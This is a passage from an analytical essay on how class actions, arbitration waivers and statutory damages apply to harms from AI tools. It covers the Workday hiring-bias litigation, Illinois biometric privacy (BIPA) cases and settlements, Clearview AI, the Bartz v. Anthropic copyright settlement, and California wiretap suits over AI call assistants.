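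The other option is to make a company liable for using an unlawful tool on somebody, whatever the effect on them. In Baker v. CVS, a man applying for a job at the pharmacy chain had to record a video interview, which an AI tool from HireVue assessed. He alleges that the tool judged his honesty and so amounted to a lie detector test, which Massachusetts bars employers from requiring. If he is right, CVS is liable to everyone who took the test, and nobody has to prove that they would otherwise have got the job. Illinois's biometric privacy law works similarly.

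Awarding money to everyone a tool was used on, harmed or not, removes most of the individual questions, but it also makes what a company pays depend less on the harm it did. If a tool wrongly rejects 100 applicants out of 10,000, the company owes money to the other 9,900 as well. Deterrence then depends on the sum per person, and too large a sum could put companies off useful tools.

### Mobley v. Workday

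A lawsuit against Workday is testing these arguments in court. Derek Mobley and other job applicants allege that the company's screening software discriminated against them because of race, age or disability. Employers use the software, but the applicants are suing its supplier.

In May 2025 a federal court in San Francisco allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), Mobley had to clear only a "low bar". The court accepted that he had alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that preliminary certification is the first of two steps, so Workday could still challenge it.

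People have to opt in to a collective action, whereas a class action includes them automatically. More than 15,000 people have joined the collective action against Workday, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), but Workday says the separate classes the plaintiffs now propose would include millions. An opt-in rule would defeat a case over $4, because few users would bother to join.

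A June 2026 ruling, discussed on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, also went mostly in the applicants' favor. The court let them sue under California's employment law, even though many live outside the state, because they allege that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. It also held that a company acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination. If the applicants prove their allegations, Workday would be liable as the tools' developer without a new statute.

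By September 2026 the plaintiffs were seeking class certification, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. Workday filed its opposition on November 10 and also asked the judge to break up the age collective. Workday's arguments, as summarized by Bot Mutiny, closely follow Wal-Mart's. Workday says that two companies built the three features at issue, using different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It adds that recruiters, not its software, decide whom to reject.

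Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined the collective. It says the plaintiffs' own declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not.

This comparison is weaker than it sounds because most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway. Comparing older and younger applicants' rejection rates with the features on and off would be more informative. But Workday says that the data the plaintiffs obtained in discovery does not include ages, and that their expert therefore did not analyse age. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

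### Contracts that rule out a class

Many disputes never reach certification because customers have agreed not to bring class actions. This waiver usually comes with an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. In AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion (2011), a couple sued over $30.22 in sales tax on phones that AT&T had advertised as free. California's courts refused to enforce class waivers in consumer contracts when a company had allegedly cheated many people out of small sums. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides that rule. Justice Breyer's dissent objected that almost nobody would sue individually over $30.

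Two years later, in American Express v. Italian Colors Restaurant, merchants argued that a class-action waiver should not apply if it made a claim impossible to pursue in practice. Friedman had been one of the lead lawyers in this litigation when he wrote with Gilles. The merchants needed an expert analysis that would cost at least several hundred thousand dollars, but none of them could recover more than $38,549. The Supreme Court enforced the waiver, holding that federal law gave the merchants a right to pursue their claims but did not guarantee that doing so would be worth the cost.

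So users cannot escape a waiver by showing that their claims are negative-value. Suppose that waivers bind 80 percent of the assistant's users. The remaining 10 million have claims worth $40 million in total. At a *q* of 0.25, the expected recovery is $10 million and the lawyer's expected fee is $2.5 million. The case still costs $5 million to bring, so no lawyer brings it. The developer's expected liability falls from $50 million to zero, and even the 10 million users without waivers lose their remedy.

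Waivers can have this effect even if they bind only some users. With these figures, the lawyer needs at least 20 million class members to break even, so the lawyer would lose money on the case if waivers bound more than 60 percent of users.

AI developers' terms have differed on whether disputes go to arbitration or to court. In 2025, OpenAI's terms for American consumers required individual arbitration and barred class actions, though new users had 30 days to opt out of arbitration. Google's general terms at the time sent disputes to the courts in its home county in California. xAI sought arbitration in a lawsuit over automatic renewals of its SuperGrok subscription, but Bot Mutiny reports that a federal judge refused because the notice on the sign-up page was not conspicuous enough.

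A class-action waiver binds only people who accepted it. Somebody who loses a place in a fitness class to another person's AI agent has signed nothing with the agent's developer. In the European Union, consumer law treats many compulsory arbitration clauses as unfair, and a 2020 directive lets approved consumer organisations seek compensation for groups. Waivers are therefore less of an obstacle there, although somebody still has to pay for the case.

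American lawyers have responded to class-action waivers with mass arbitration, in which they file thousands of individual claims at once. Companies often promise to pay most of the arbitration fees, which costs little when few people file. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with more than 5,000 couriers, at a cost of over $9 million in arbitration fees. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause for consumers in 2021, after lawyers filed more than 75,000 demands on behalf of owners of its Echo voice assistant.

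Suppose a law firm signs up 40,000 of the assistant's users and each case costs the developer $1,500 in arbitration fees. The developer would owe $60 million over claims worth $160,000. If it expected this, it would fix the flaw. But the bill depends on how many clients the firm can find and what the arbitrators charge, and hardly at all on the harm, so a developer that had harmed no one could face the same bill under the same fee schedule.

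Companies and arbitration providers have since found ways to lower these costs. Providers have cut their fees for large groups of similar cases, and OpenAI's 2025 terms grouped similar claims from the same lawyers into batches of up to 50. If each batch of 50 cost the developer what one case did before, its bill for 40,000 claims would fall from $60 million to $1.2 million, and it would then do better to leave the flaw alone than to fix it.

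### Harms that only the group can prove

Some users who are not bound by a waiver and have a willing lawyer still cannot prove that the AI harmed them personally. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of a brokerage whose chatbot recommends investments. The firm must act in its customers' interests, but evidence shows that the chatbot favours products that earn the firm more. It recommended those products to 5,000 customers, while a fair chatbot would have recommended them to 4,000. The bias therefore led to 1,000 wrong recommendations, but nobody can tell which customers received them.

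He calls this a probabilistic wrong. The chance that bias misled any one customer is only 20 percent, well short of the "more probable than not" standard that *Causation in Tort* describes. If a bad recommendation cost $500, the firm did $500,000 of harm, yet all 5,000 customers would lose if they sued individually.

A court could instead presume that bias affected everyone who received the recommendation, but the firm would then pay $2.5 million, five times the harm. Wilf-Townsend suggests adapting an approach that the law professor David Rosenberg proposed for people exposed to toxic chemicals. The court would calculate the group's total harm, $500,000, and give each of the 5,000 customers $100, or 20 percent of a full award, so the firm's total payment would equal the harm. Under the same method, the shop in the earlier example, whose filter refused 44,000 refunds instead of 40,000, would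 pay each customer it refused one-eleventh of a refund.

Even a better algorithm might not identify the real victims, because there may be no single correct recommendation for a customer. It might work for the cancer-screening tool, since a tumour is either there or not. But two fair chatbots could each recommend the high-profit products to 4,000 people and pick different people, and even the same chatbot may give the same customer different advice on another day. Rerunning the conversations would give a list of 1,000 names, but a second run could give a different list.

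Courts have been reluctant to award proportional damages. Four thousand people would receive money for a harm they never suffered, which also raises a standing problem in federal court, while the 1,000 real victims would get a fifth of what they lost. Neither the overpayment nor the underpayment matters much for deterrence, because the firm pays the right total. But courts also exist to decide whether this defendant wronged this plaintiff, and proportional damages leave that question unanswered.

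Courts also distrust the use of statistics to decide claims in bulk. In Wal-Mart's case, the federal appeals court had thought a judge could decide a sample of claims and apply the results to the rest. The Supreme Court called this "Trial by Formula" and rejected it, partly because a procedural rule cannot take away a company's right to defend itself against each claim. According to *Random Sampling of and in Adjudications* (2025), even people who want to help victims of widespread wrongs have put much less hope in statistical adjudication than in class actions.

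The Court was more receptive in Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo (2016), in which workers at a pork plant wanted pay for time spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson had kept no records of that time, so an expert estimated averages from videos. The Court allowed the averages because each worker could have used them in an individual suit. That reasoning doesn't help the brokerage's customers, since a customer who could show only a 20 percent chance of harm would lose an individual suit. A legislature could change the rule on causation, and a class action would then give courts a practical way to apply the new rule.

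Wilf-Townsend's other category, aggregate wrongs, is harder for the law to handle. He imagines a group of little-known authors whose books a company unlawfully used to train a language model. They ask for the profits the company made from their work. The company shows that removing any one author's book would not have changed the model or the company's revenue, but the authors show that removing all of their books would have made the model too poor to sell. Each author's share of the profit seems to be zero, although the group's contribution was essential. The same could happen with personal data that is worthless until a company combines it with everyone else's.

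A class action normally combines claims that people already have, and none of the authors has one. Under the Rules Enabling Act, a procedural rule such as Rule 23 cannot create new rights for them. Proportional damages for a known number of victims do not solve this problem, because it does not come from uncertainty about who lost out.

Porat and Posner's *Aggregation and Law* shows that courts generally refuse to add weak claims together, even for a single plaintiff. If a plaintiff brings two independent claims, each with a 40 percent chance of being valid, the chance that at least one is valid is 64 percent, but the plaintiff will usually lose both. Courts also usually refuse a remedy when two claims would justify one only in combination, which is closer to the situation of authors with claims against AI developers. But Porat and Posner find numerous exceptions, so a court that wanted to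 help those authors would have some precedent.

A court would still have to decide which authors belong in the group. Suppose a model was trained on a million books, each by a different author, and would have failed commercially if any 100,000 of them had been left out. Ten separate groups of 100,000 authors could each show that the company would have earned nothing without their books, and each could claim the entire profit, so the company would owe ten times what it made. A single class of all million authors would avoid this, because the court could divide the profit among them once.

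## Fixed damages per person: the Illinois biometric privacy law

In 2008 Illinois introduced statutory damages for the misuse of biometric data, meaning body measurements that can identify a person, such as a fingerprint or the geometry of a face. The law grew out of the bankruptcy of Pay by Touch, a company that let shoppers pay by scanning a finger. Morrison Foerster's *Getting BIPA Right* recounts that the company's database linked finger scans to names, addresses and credit card numbers, and that thousands of customers did not know what would happen to their data.

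A company that stores somebody's fingerprint without asking usually costs that person no money. But people can't replace a stolen fingerprint the way they can a social security number. The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), known as BIPA, gives this as a reason for regulating such data, and it lets individuals sue over violations. Texas has a similar law, but only its attorney general can enforce it. BIPA is therefore the fullest test so far of putting a price on a small, intangible harm.

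### What the law requires

BIPA covers fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the retina or iris, and scans of hand or face geometry. Before collecting any of these, a private company must tell people in writing that it is doing so, why, and for how long, and get their written consent, which can be an electronic signature. It must publish a schedule for destroying the data, and must destroy them once they have served their purpose or within three years of its last contact with the person, whichever comes first. It cannot sell the data, needs consent for most disclosures, and must take reasonable care to keep them secure.

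"Any person aggrieved" by a violation can sue. A company owes $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, or the person's actual loss if that is larger. A plaintiff who wins can also recover legal costs, including lawyers' and experts' fees.

These sums make a lawsuit much easier to justify, though not always for one person suing alone. Suppose again that a suit costs $10,000. A plaintiff who wins $1,000 and gets those costs back has $11,000, so suing alone makes financial sense only if the chance of winning is above 91 percent. With a $5,000 award, the chance has to be above 67 percent. Those thresholds are high, but a company that never asked for consent has few defenses.

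The effect is larger in a class action. Suppose the assistant in the running example also made a voiceprint of every user without asking, and 2 million of its 50 million users live in Illinois. At $1,000 each, the developer would owe $2 billion. It would spend $30 million to avoid this if the chance of enforcement were above 1.5 percent, compared with 15 percent for the $4 losses. A consent screen would cost far less than that $30 million.

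### How the potential bill reached $17 billion

Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues (2025), in *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation*, describe BIPA litigation as largely dormant until 2015. In 2018, plaintiffs still brought only 12 cases that reached federal court, but by 2020 the annual figure was 173.

The main change in between was the Illinois Supreme Court's ruling in Rosenbach v. Six Flags (January 2019). Stacy Rosenbach had sued the amusement park company for scanning her 14-year-old son's thumb for a season pass. Six Flags argued that the boy was not "aggrieved" because he had suffered no actual harm. The court held that a violation of his rights under the law was enough, without any further injury. It pointed out that private suits were the law's only means of enforcement. It also thought obeying the law would cost companies little compared with the harm that could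 follow if they did not.

Fensom and colleagues link the rise in cases to this ruling and others that made suing more attractive. That is plausible, but companies were also using more biometric technology over the same period. The figures cover only federal courts, so they leave out cases that stayed in state courts, where BIPA class actions usually begin. (Whether somebody with no further injury can sue in federal court is a separate matter of standing.)

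Two rulings in February 2023 then raised the amount at stake in each case. In Tims v. Black Horse Carriers, the employer, a trucking company, argued that people had only one year to sue, the limit Illinois applies to some privacy claims. The Illinois Supreme Court unanimously chose five years for every kind of BIPA claim, so a class could include several more years of workers or customers.

The other case, Cothron v. White Castle, was about how to count violations. Latrina Cothron managed a White Castle restaurant, where staff scanned a finger to see their pay stubs and use the computers. She alleged that the company had not sought her consent until 2018, ten years after BIPA took effect. White Castle argued that any claim arose at her first scan after the law passed, which would have meant she sued too late. The court held, by four votes to three, that a new claim arises with every scan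 and every transmission of the data.

If each claim carried its own $1,000, an employee who scanned a finger at a timeclock once a day for 250 working days could claim $250,000 for the year, or $1.25 million if the employer was reckless. Scanning out as well as in would double those figures to $500,000 and $2.5 million. At that rate, a reckless employer would owe one worker $12.5 million over the full five years. Sending each scan to an outside payroll company could double the total again, because BIPA has a separate rule on disclosure.

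White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 current and former employees, or about $1.8 million each, and warned the court of "annihilative liability". The majority replied that the legislature should address that concern. According to Capitol News Illinois, the majority also saw no sign that lawmakers had meant to authorise "the financial destruction of a business". It described damages under BIPA as discretionary and thought a trial judge could choose an award that would deter violations without destroying the company.

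The dissenting judges argued that a person loses control of a fingerprint only once, when the company first collects it. That seems to describe the harm correctly. An employee who scans a finger 1,000 times is hardly 1,000 times worse off than one who scans it once, so damages that rise with every scan no longer reflect *h*. They don't correct for a low *q* either, since daily scans don't make an employer more likely to escape a lawsuit.

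Charging for each further scan does give an employer that discovers its mistake a reason to stop. If only the first scan counts, the employer owes its existing staff the same amount whether it stops after a month or carries on for years. But a charge much smaller than $1,000 would be enough, and a court can also order the employer to stop.

### One recovery per person

Illinois lawmakers amended the law on August 2, 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation, and that person can recover at most once. A similar limit applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient. The employee with $12.5 million in claims over a time clock would now have a claim for $5,000.

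A person may still recover more than $5,000 under the new limit. The limit covers collection and disclosure, but BIPA has separate rules on retention, sale and security. The law firm ZwillGen reports that in one early case, a federal judge allowed for one award under each of three sections, or up to $15,000. A company that used both fingerprints and face scans might owe more, because those are different data and probably different methods.

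The amendment also kept the five-year limit for suing and Cothron's rule about when claims arise. A company that keeps scanning without consent can therefore still be sued up to five years after the last scan, although more scans no longer increase each person's award.

Lawmakers did not specify whether the amendment applied to cases already filed. The federal judge who contemplated $15,000 first decided that it did. A week later, another judge in the same district, the Northern District of Illinois, disagreed in *Schwartz v. Supply Network, Inc*, and further rulings against retroactivity followed. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, then heard three cases together. One of its judges said at the hearing that "billions of dollars of consequences" depended on how the court labelled the change, according to Law360's *Reginald Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*.

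The lead plaintiff, Reginald Clay, alleged that the railway Union Pacific had made him scan his fingerprint about 1,500 times to enter its facilities. At $5,000 a scan, his claim was worth up to $7.5 million. On April 1, 2026, a unanimous panel held in Clay v. Union Pacific that the amendment applied to pending cases, which cut his maximum for those scans to $5,000.

*Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*, by Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, explains the court's reasoning. When Illinois lawmakers do not specify whether a change in the law applies to the past, courts ask whether it is procedural or substantive. Only procedural changes apply to pending cases, and Illinois courts treat a change in remedies as procedural. The court concluded that this was a change in remedies because lawmakers had amended the section on damages and left alone the section that sets out companies'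 duties, and because the new wording limits a person's "recovery" without permitting anything that BIPA had prohibited.

The court also relied on Cothron's remark that damages are discretionary. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains that, in the court's view, the sums set by BIPA are a maximum, not a minimum. Plaintiffs had no guarantee of any particular award, so the amendment took away nothing that already belonged to them.

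The plaintiffs mainly argued that Cothron had made every scan a separate violation, so merging thousands of violations into one had to be a substantive change. The court replied that Cothron had decided only when a claim arises, not what counts as a violation when a judge sets damages. The distinction is subtle, and some commentary in 2023 missed it. Taft's *Illinois Supreme Court Calls Upon the Legislature To Fix BIPA*, for example, interpreted Cothron as making every scan a separate violation. The point about discretion is a better answer to the plaintiffs, because it is in the Cothron opinion itself.

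The plaintiffs also argued that lowering damages is a substantive change because it affects how people behave outside court, and that the Constitution barred applying the cut to them. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the court rejected both arguments and added that Illinois plaintiffs have no right to a particular remedy.

The argument about behaviour raises a problem for deterrence, whatever its legal merits. Cutting the damages for old scans can't make companies behave worse in the past. But if companies learn that lawmakers will cut damages once the total looks ruinous, they will take large statutory sums less seriously from the start. This matters most when harm is spread across many people, because the total grows with the number of victims. It matters less here, because White Castle and other employers had mostly set up their systems before anybody expected to pay for every scan.

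Clay does not settle the matter for Illinois's own courts, because a federal court can only predict how the Illinois Supreme Court would read a state law. The Seventh Circuit had "a high degree of confidence" in its prediction, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins notes, but several state courts had earlier reached the opposite conclusion, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*. The Illinois Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled on the question. Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) nevertheless reported in July that lawyers expected Clay to lower settlements.

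Until the state's highest court decides, workers with old claims have reason to prefer state court, and employers federal court. The disagreement will matter less with time, since after August 2029 it will be too late to sue over scans from before the amendment.

The amendment also makes class actions more important. A worker with 1,500 scans and a possible $7.5 million had good reason to sue alone. Amundsen Davis' *Seventh Circuit Ruling Curbs BIPA Damages for Illinois Businesses* predicts that Clay will end individual suits for hundreds of thousands of dollars. A worker with $1,000 at stake again needs either a 91 percent chance of winning or many fellow plaintiffs.

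### What companies have paid

Companies have paid far less than they warned they could owe. White Castle settled for about $9.4 million, less than 0.1% of the $17 billion it had estimated.

| Case | Settlement | People in the class | Average per person, before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (face templates from photos) | $650 million | about 6.9 million | $94 |
| BNSF (truck drivers' fingerprints) | $75 million | about 45,600 | $1,640 |
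| White Castle (employees' fingerprints) | $9.4 million | about 9,700 | $970 |
| Pret A Manger (employees' fingerprints) | $677,000 | about 800 | $850 |

The Facebook case concerned a feature that recognised people in photos and suggested tagging them. The judge questioned an early deal for $550 million because it was a small fraction of what BIPA allowed, and Facebook then added $100 million. About 1.6 million people filed claims, or 23 percent of the class, well above the 9 percent median in the FTC's study of class settlements. Because most of the class did not claim, each claimant could expect at least $345.

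Even at $1,000 per person, Facebook would have owed $6.9 billion. It settled for about 9 percent of that, or less than 1 percent of its 2020 revenue.

Rogers v. BNSF was the first BIPA class action to reach a jury verdict. Richard Rogers and other truck drivers had to scan their fingerprints to enter the freight railway's yards. In October 2022 the jury found 45,600 reckless or intentional violations, one for each driver, and the judge awarded $5,000 for each, a total of $228 million. After the court in Cothron described damages as discretionary, the judge set the award aside so that a new jury could decide the amount. BNSF settled for $75 million before that trial.

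The National Law Review reports Pret A Manger's settlement over a fingerprint timeclock. The total was far smaller than Facebook's, but the amount per person was much larger.

In these four cases, employers and the railway paid roughly $1,000 per class member, the amount BIPA sets for negligence. Facebook, with by far the largest class, paid about a tenth of that. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in the strength of the evidence as well as in size. But there is reason to expect larger classes to receive less per person. A company can pay 800 people $1,000 each, but the same amount for each of millions of people can be more than a judge would award or the company could survive. The Constitution may also limit very large totals.

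The damages set by the statute are therefore a poor guide to what a developer should expect to pay for diffuse harm. With 2 million users in Illinois, the assistant's developer faces $2 billion under the statute but only $188 million at Facebook's average of $94. If damages were $188 million, spending $30 million on prevention would pay off only if *q* were above 16 percent, about the same threshold as for the $4 losses. Fixed damages still help a great deal when prevention means adding a consent screen, but they would do much less for a privacy harm that is expensive to prevent.

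The settlements also weaken the charge of "annihilative liability", because no company in the table paid close to the per-scan figures. The threat may still have pushed companies into paying more than a claim was worth, since even a company with a good defence would fear a small chance of a $17 billion judgment. The amendment removes most of that pressure from employers, but it doesn't help a company with millions of users, which would still face billions of dollars in damages at $1,000 per user.

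### A settlement paid in a share of the company

Clearview AI sells what the Seventh Circuit called "a search engine for faces". It collects photographs from public websites and uses AI to turn each face into a set of numbers. A customer can upload a picture of a stranger and find other pictures of the same person, often with a name attached. After The New York Times exposed the company in January 2020, people sued on behalf of everyone in the United States whose face was in its database.

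Clearview could not have paid the damages set by BIPA. Illinois has about 13 million residents, so $1,000 for each would total about $13 billion, and Clearview was worth about $225 million in January 2024. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. A retired judge who mediated the talks said Clearview could not pay even tens of millions. The two sides therefore agreed that the class would get the cash value of a 23 percent stake, worth about $52 million, if Clearview sold itself or listed on a stock exchange. A court-appointed official could instead sell the right to that money or, until September 2027, demand 17 percent of the company's revenue since the settlement's approval.

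Each Illinois resident would have received ten shares of this fund. Residents of California, New York and Virginia would have received five each, and everyone else one. Nobody knows how many people are in the class. If it included the whole population and everyone claimed, a share would be worth about 7 cents and an Illinois resident would get about 70 cents. If only 4 percent claimed, the weighted average in the FTC's study, those sums would rise to about $1.80 and $18. Lawyers' fees would reduce all these amounts.

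Two class members, represented by Public Citizen, objected that the deal did nothing to stop Clearview's conduct and might never pay anybody. They also thought it unfair to tie victims' compensation to the growth of the business that had invaded their privacy. Several states supported the objectors. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reported that the states wanted Clearview to at least let everyone in the class opt out of its database.

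Writing for the Seventh Circuit in *In re Clearview AI*, Judge Hamilton (2026) rejected most of these objections. BIPA protected only the Illinois residents, and an earlier settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union already barred Clearview from giving private companies access unless it complied with BIPA. He considered the claims of people in other states speculative, and an uncertain stake better than bankruptcy, which might have left the class with cents on the dollar. He thought the objection that it was unfair to turn victims into investors might carry weight elsewhere, but the objectors had not identified any statute that Clearview's current business clearly violated.

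The court still threw out the settlement on July 13, 2026, because of how the lawyers had divided the money. Every representative who approved the deal came from a state whose residents would get five or ten shares, so nobody had negotiated on behalf of the people who would get one. Hamilton accepted that Illinois residents had stronger claims but saw no way to tell whether ten to one was a fair ratio. He also called it a potential "red flag" that all eight original representatives had refused the deal and the lead lawyers had replaced them. The case went back to the lower court.

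A stake in the company is something of a deterrent, because losing almost a quarter of a business is a serious penalty for its founders, and the payment grows if the business does well. But the payment cannot exceed what the company is worth, so a start-up that expects to pay this way has no reason to care whether it scans a million faces or a hundred million. The stake also does little to discourage Clearview from continuing, because its owners would keep 77 percent of any future gains.

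### Photos, virtual glasses and meeting transcribers

Fensom and colleagues counted 909 federal cases from January 2015 to September 2024. Of these, 52 percent involved fingerprints, 40 percent face geometry and 7 percent voiceprints, with some involving more than one. Workers mostly sue over fingerprints and consumers over faces. Such suits have continued since Clay. Bilyk (2026) reports in *State contractor exemption doesn’t shield UP from truckers’ IL fingerprint scan suit* that in October 2026 truck drivers won permission to go ahead with a class action against Union Pacific, which had argued that BIPA's exemption for government contractors protected it.

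The largest pending claim against an AI feature concerns Apple's Photos app, which groups pictures by the faces in them. A federal judge let the class action advance in June 2026, and the Seventh Circuit then refused to hear Apple's appeal against certification. Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*, puts the maximum at $32.5 billion, or $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people. At Facebook's average of $94 per person, a class of that size would get about $610 million.

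BIPA cases can depend on where the software stores the data. An Illinois appeals court rejected a suit over the face and fingerprint locks on Apple's devices because the data stayed on the device, outside the company's control. In August 2026 phone and tablet users lost a similar case against Samsung. Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit* reported that the users had not plausibly alleged the company had their data. A developer whose model runs on the customer's own phone may therefore owe nothing for an analysis that would cost it $1,000 per person on its own servers. That may be sensible, since data are harder to misuse if the company never has them.

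BIPA does not cover face scans collected for health care. When an eyewear company was sued over its AI tool for trying on glasses online, it argued that this exemption applied. A lower court dismissed the suit, but the Seventh Circuit revived it in July 2026 because the judge needed more evidence, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool*.

Newer problems come from AI meeting assistants, which join a video call, transcribe it and label who said what. To label the speakers, the software typically turns each stretch of speech into a list of numbers that describes the voice, then groups the stretches that sound alike. In December 2025 an Illinois woman sued one developer, Fireflies.AI, alleging that its assistant had recorded her voiceprint in a meeting without her written consent. She had no account with the company, and somebody else had switched the assistant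 on.

Many people in such meetings are in her position. The host has accepted the developer's terms, but BIPA requires the speaker's consent. The host's class waiver does not bind the guests either, so the developer could still face a class action by everyone its customers talk to.

Much will depend on whether the numbers count as a voiceprint. Morrison Foerster argues that BIPA covers only data that can identify somebody. In Zellmer v. Meta (2024), a federal appeals court in California took a similar view of face data from photos of people who did not use Facebook, because the company could not identify them from it. On this reading, an assistant that separates "Speaker 1" from "Speaker 2" and then deletes the numbers would have a good defence, but one that recognises the same guest at the next meeting would not.

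## Fixed damages in suits against AI developers

Fixed damages are much older in copyright than in biometric privacy. The federal Copyright Act lets owners who registered a work in time choose statutory damages instead of proving their loss. The usual range is $750 to $30,000 for each work copied. An award can rise to $150,000 if the copying was wilful, or fall to $200 if the copier reasonably believed it was lawful. An author whose novel an AI company downloads without paying may have lost only the price of one copy, so even the usual minimum of $750 can far exceed the loss.

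### Bartz v. Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, downloaded about five million files from one online library of pirated books, LibGen, and two million from another, PiLiMi. Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued the company in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use, as was scanning books that Anthropic had bought, but that downloading pirated copies to keep was not.

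A month later Alsup certified a class of people who owned the copyright in the pirated books. Anthropic had argued that they should sue individually because statutory damages are "designed to give litigation value to each individual case", according to the legal newspaper Daily Journal. Alsup replied in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) that without a class there would probably be no case. Few authors could match Anthropic's resources, whatever damages the statute offered them.

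Fixed damages also made the class easier to certify. A jury sets the sum by considering the copier's state of mind, the need for deterrence and the actual loss. Alsup saw no evidence that Anthropic's state of mind differed from book to book. A catalogue that Anthropic had downloaded with the LibGen files could also help identify the books it took. He refused to certify a class for a third pirated collection, Books3, because its file names were too unreliable to identify the books.

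Anthropic warned of "ruinous" damages, since $150,000 for each of five million books would be $750 billion. Alsup answered that an earlier appeals court ruling, Bateman v. American Multi-Cinema, barred him from refusing to certify a class because the defendant might owe too much. He added that otherwise a company could escape liability by copying on a large enough scale. Anthropic asked the appeals court to step in, warning in its brief of "hundreds of billions of dollars in statutory damages", according to Law360. The company agreed to settle in August 2025, before that court ruled.

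Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the $1.5 billion settlement final approval in July 2026. Her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) lists 482,460 works and a payment of about $3,000 per work before costs and fees, four times the $750 minimum. The settlement is about 2 percent of the $72 billion Anthropic would have owed for the same works at the maximum of $150,000 each.

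Owners had claimed 91.3 percent of the works by April 2026, compared with a median claims rate of 9 percent in the FTC's study. A $3,000 share makes it worthwhile to fill in a form, and the administrator had contact details from publishers and authors' groups. None of the money goes back to Anthropic, so a low claims rate would not have made the settlement cheaper.

The class's lawyers asked for $187.5 million, almost seven times what they would have earned at their hourly rates. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that the judge awarded them about $101.5 million, leaving $3,127 for each work claimed. Authors often have to split that equally with their publishers. Law firms outside the class's legal team have filed two appeals over fees, and a class member has filed one over the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books, so authors may have to wait for their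 money.

The claims that survived against Anthropic concerned the pirated copies of the books, and Alsup had held the company liable for those copies whether or not it trained on them. News reports can give the impression that Anthropic paid for training on the books. The Associated Press (2026), for example, described the payment as following the use of pirated copies to train Claude. In the settlement, however, Anthropic stated that no part of the two collections was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. The authors kept any claims over the output of Anthropic's models, and over anything the company did from August 25, 2025.

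The settlement therefore gives developers a strong reason to buy books but very little reason to avoid training on them. Buying a book for each of the seven million files would have cost $140 million, assuming a price of $20 a book. A developer that expects to pay $1.5 billion if caught will buy the books as long as *q* is above about 9 percent. But if the real harm to authors is competition from AI-written books, this payment does nothing to prevent it.

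The class included only books whose owners had registered the copyright in time, which is partly why the 482,460 works are a small fraction of the seven million files. Some files must also be duplicates. Authors outside the class keep their claims, but those who registered too late for statutory damages would have to prove an actual loss or a share of Anthropic's profits. If they can prove only a lost sale, they are in the same position as the user who lost $4.

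Some authors think their claims are worth much more than $3,000. Owners of 1,802 works opted out of the settlement in time, and Writer Beware reports that 100 authors and publishers who left have filed their own suits. A separate suit can make financial sense because up to $150,000 is at stake for each book.

### AI that listens to calls and chats

California's Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) dates from 1967. Section 631 prohibits wiretapping, including reading a message in transit without the consent of everyone involved, and section 632 prohibits recording a confidential conversation without that consent. *How Close Is Close Enough* (Hua, 2026) gives the damages as $5,000 per violation, five times what BIPA sets for negligence.

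Lawmakers were thinking of people who tapped telephone lines, but the recent suits are about software that answers, transcribes or analyses calls for a business. A business that takes part in a call cannot wiretap it under section 631, so liability depends largely on whether the AI vendor is a separate listener or the business's tool, like a tape recorder. Some judges treat the vendor as an extension of the business unless it uses the conversations for its own purposes. Others ask only whether it could do so.

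The capability test is much worse for AI developers because call recordings are useful for improving a model. In February 2025, a federal judge in San Francisco applied the test to Google's AI product for call centres in Ambriz v. Google. Goodwin (2025), a law firm, explains that the product could count as a third-party wiretap because Google was able to use the data for its own benefit. The plaintiffs did not have to show that Google had used the data that way.

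Judge Susan Illston took the same approach that August in Taylor v. ConverseNow. Eliza Taylor had phoned Domino's to order a pizza, and an AI assistant from ConverseNow handled the call. According to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025), she alleged that her name, address and card details passed through ConverseNow's servers. Wilson Sonsini (2025), another law firm, notes that the judge let her proceed under sections 631 and 632.

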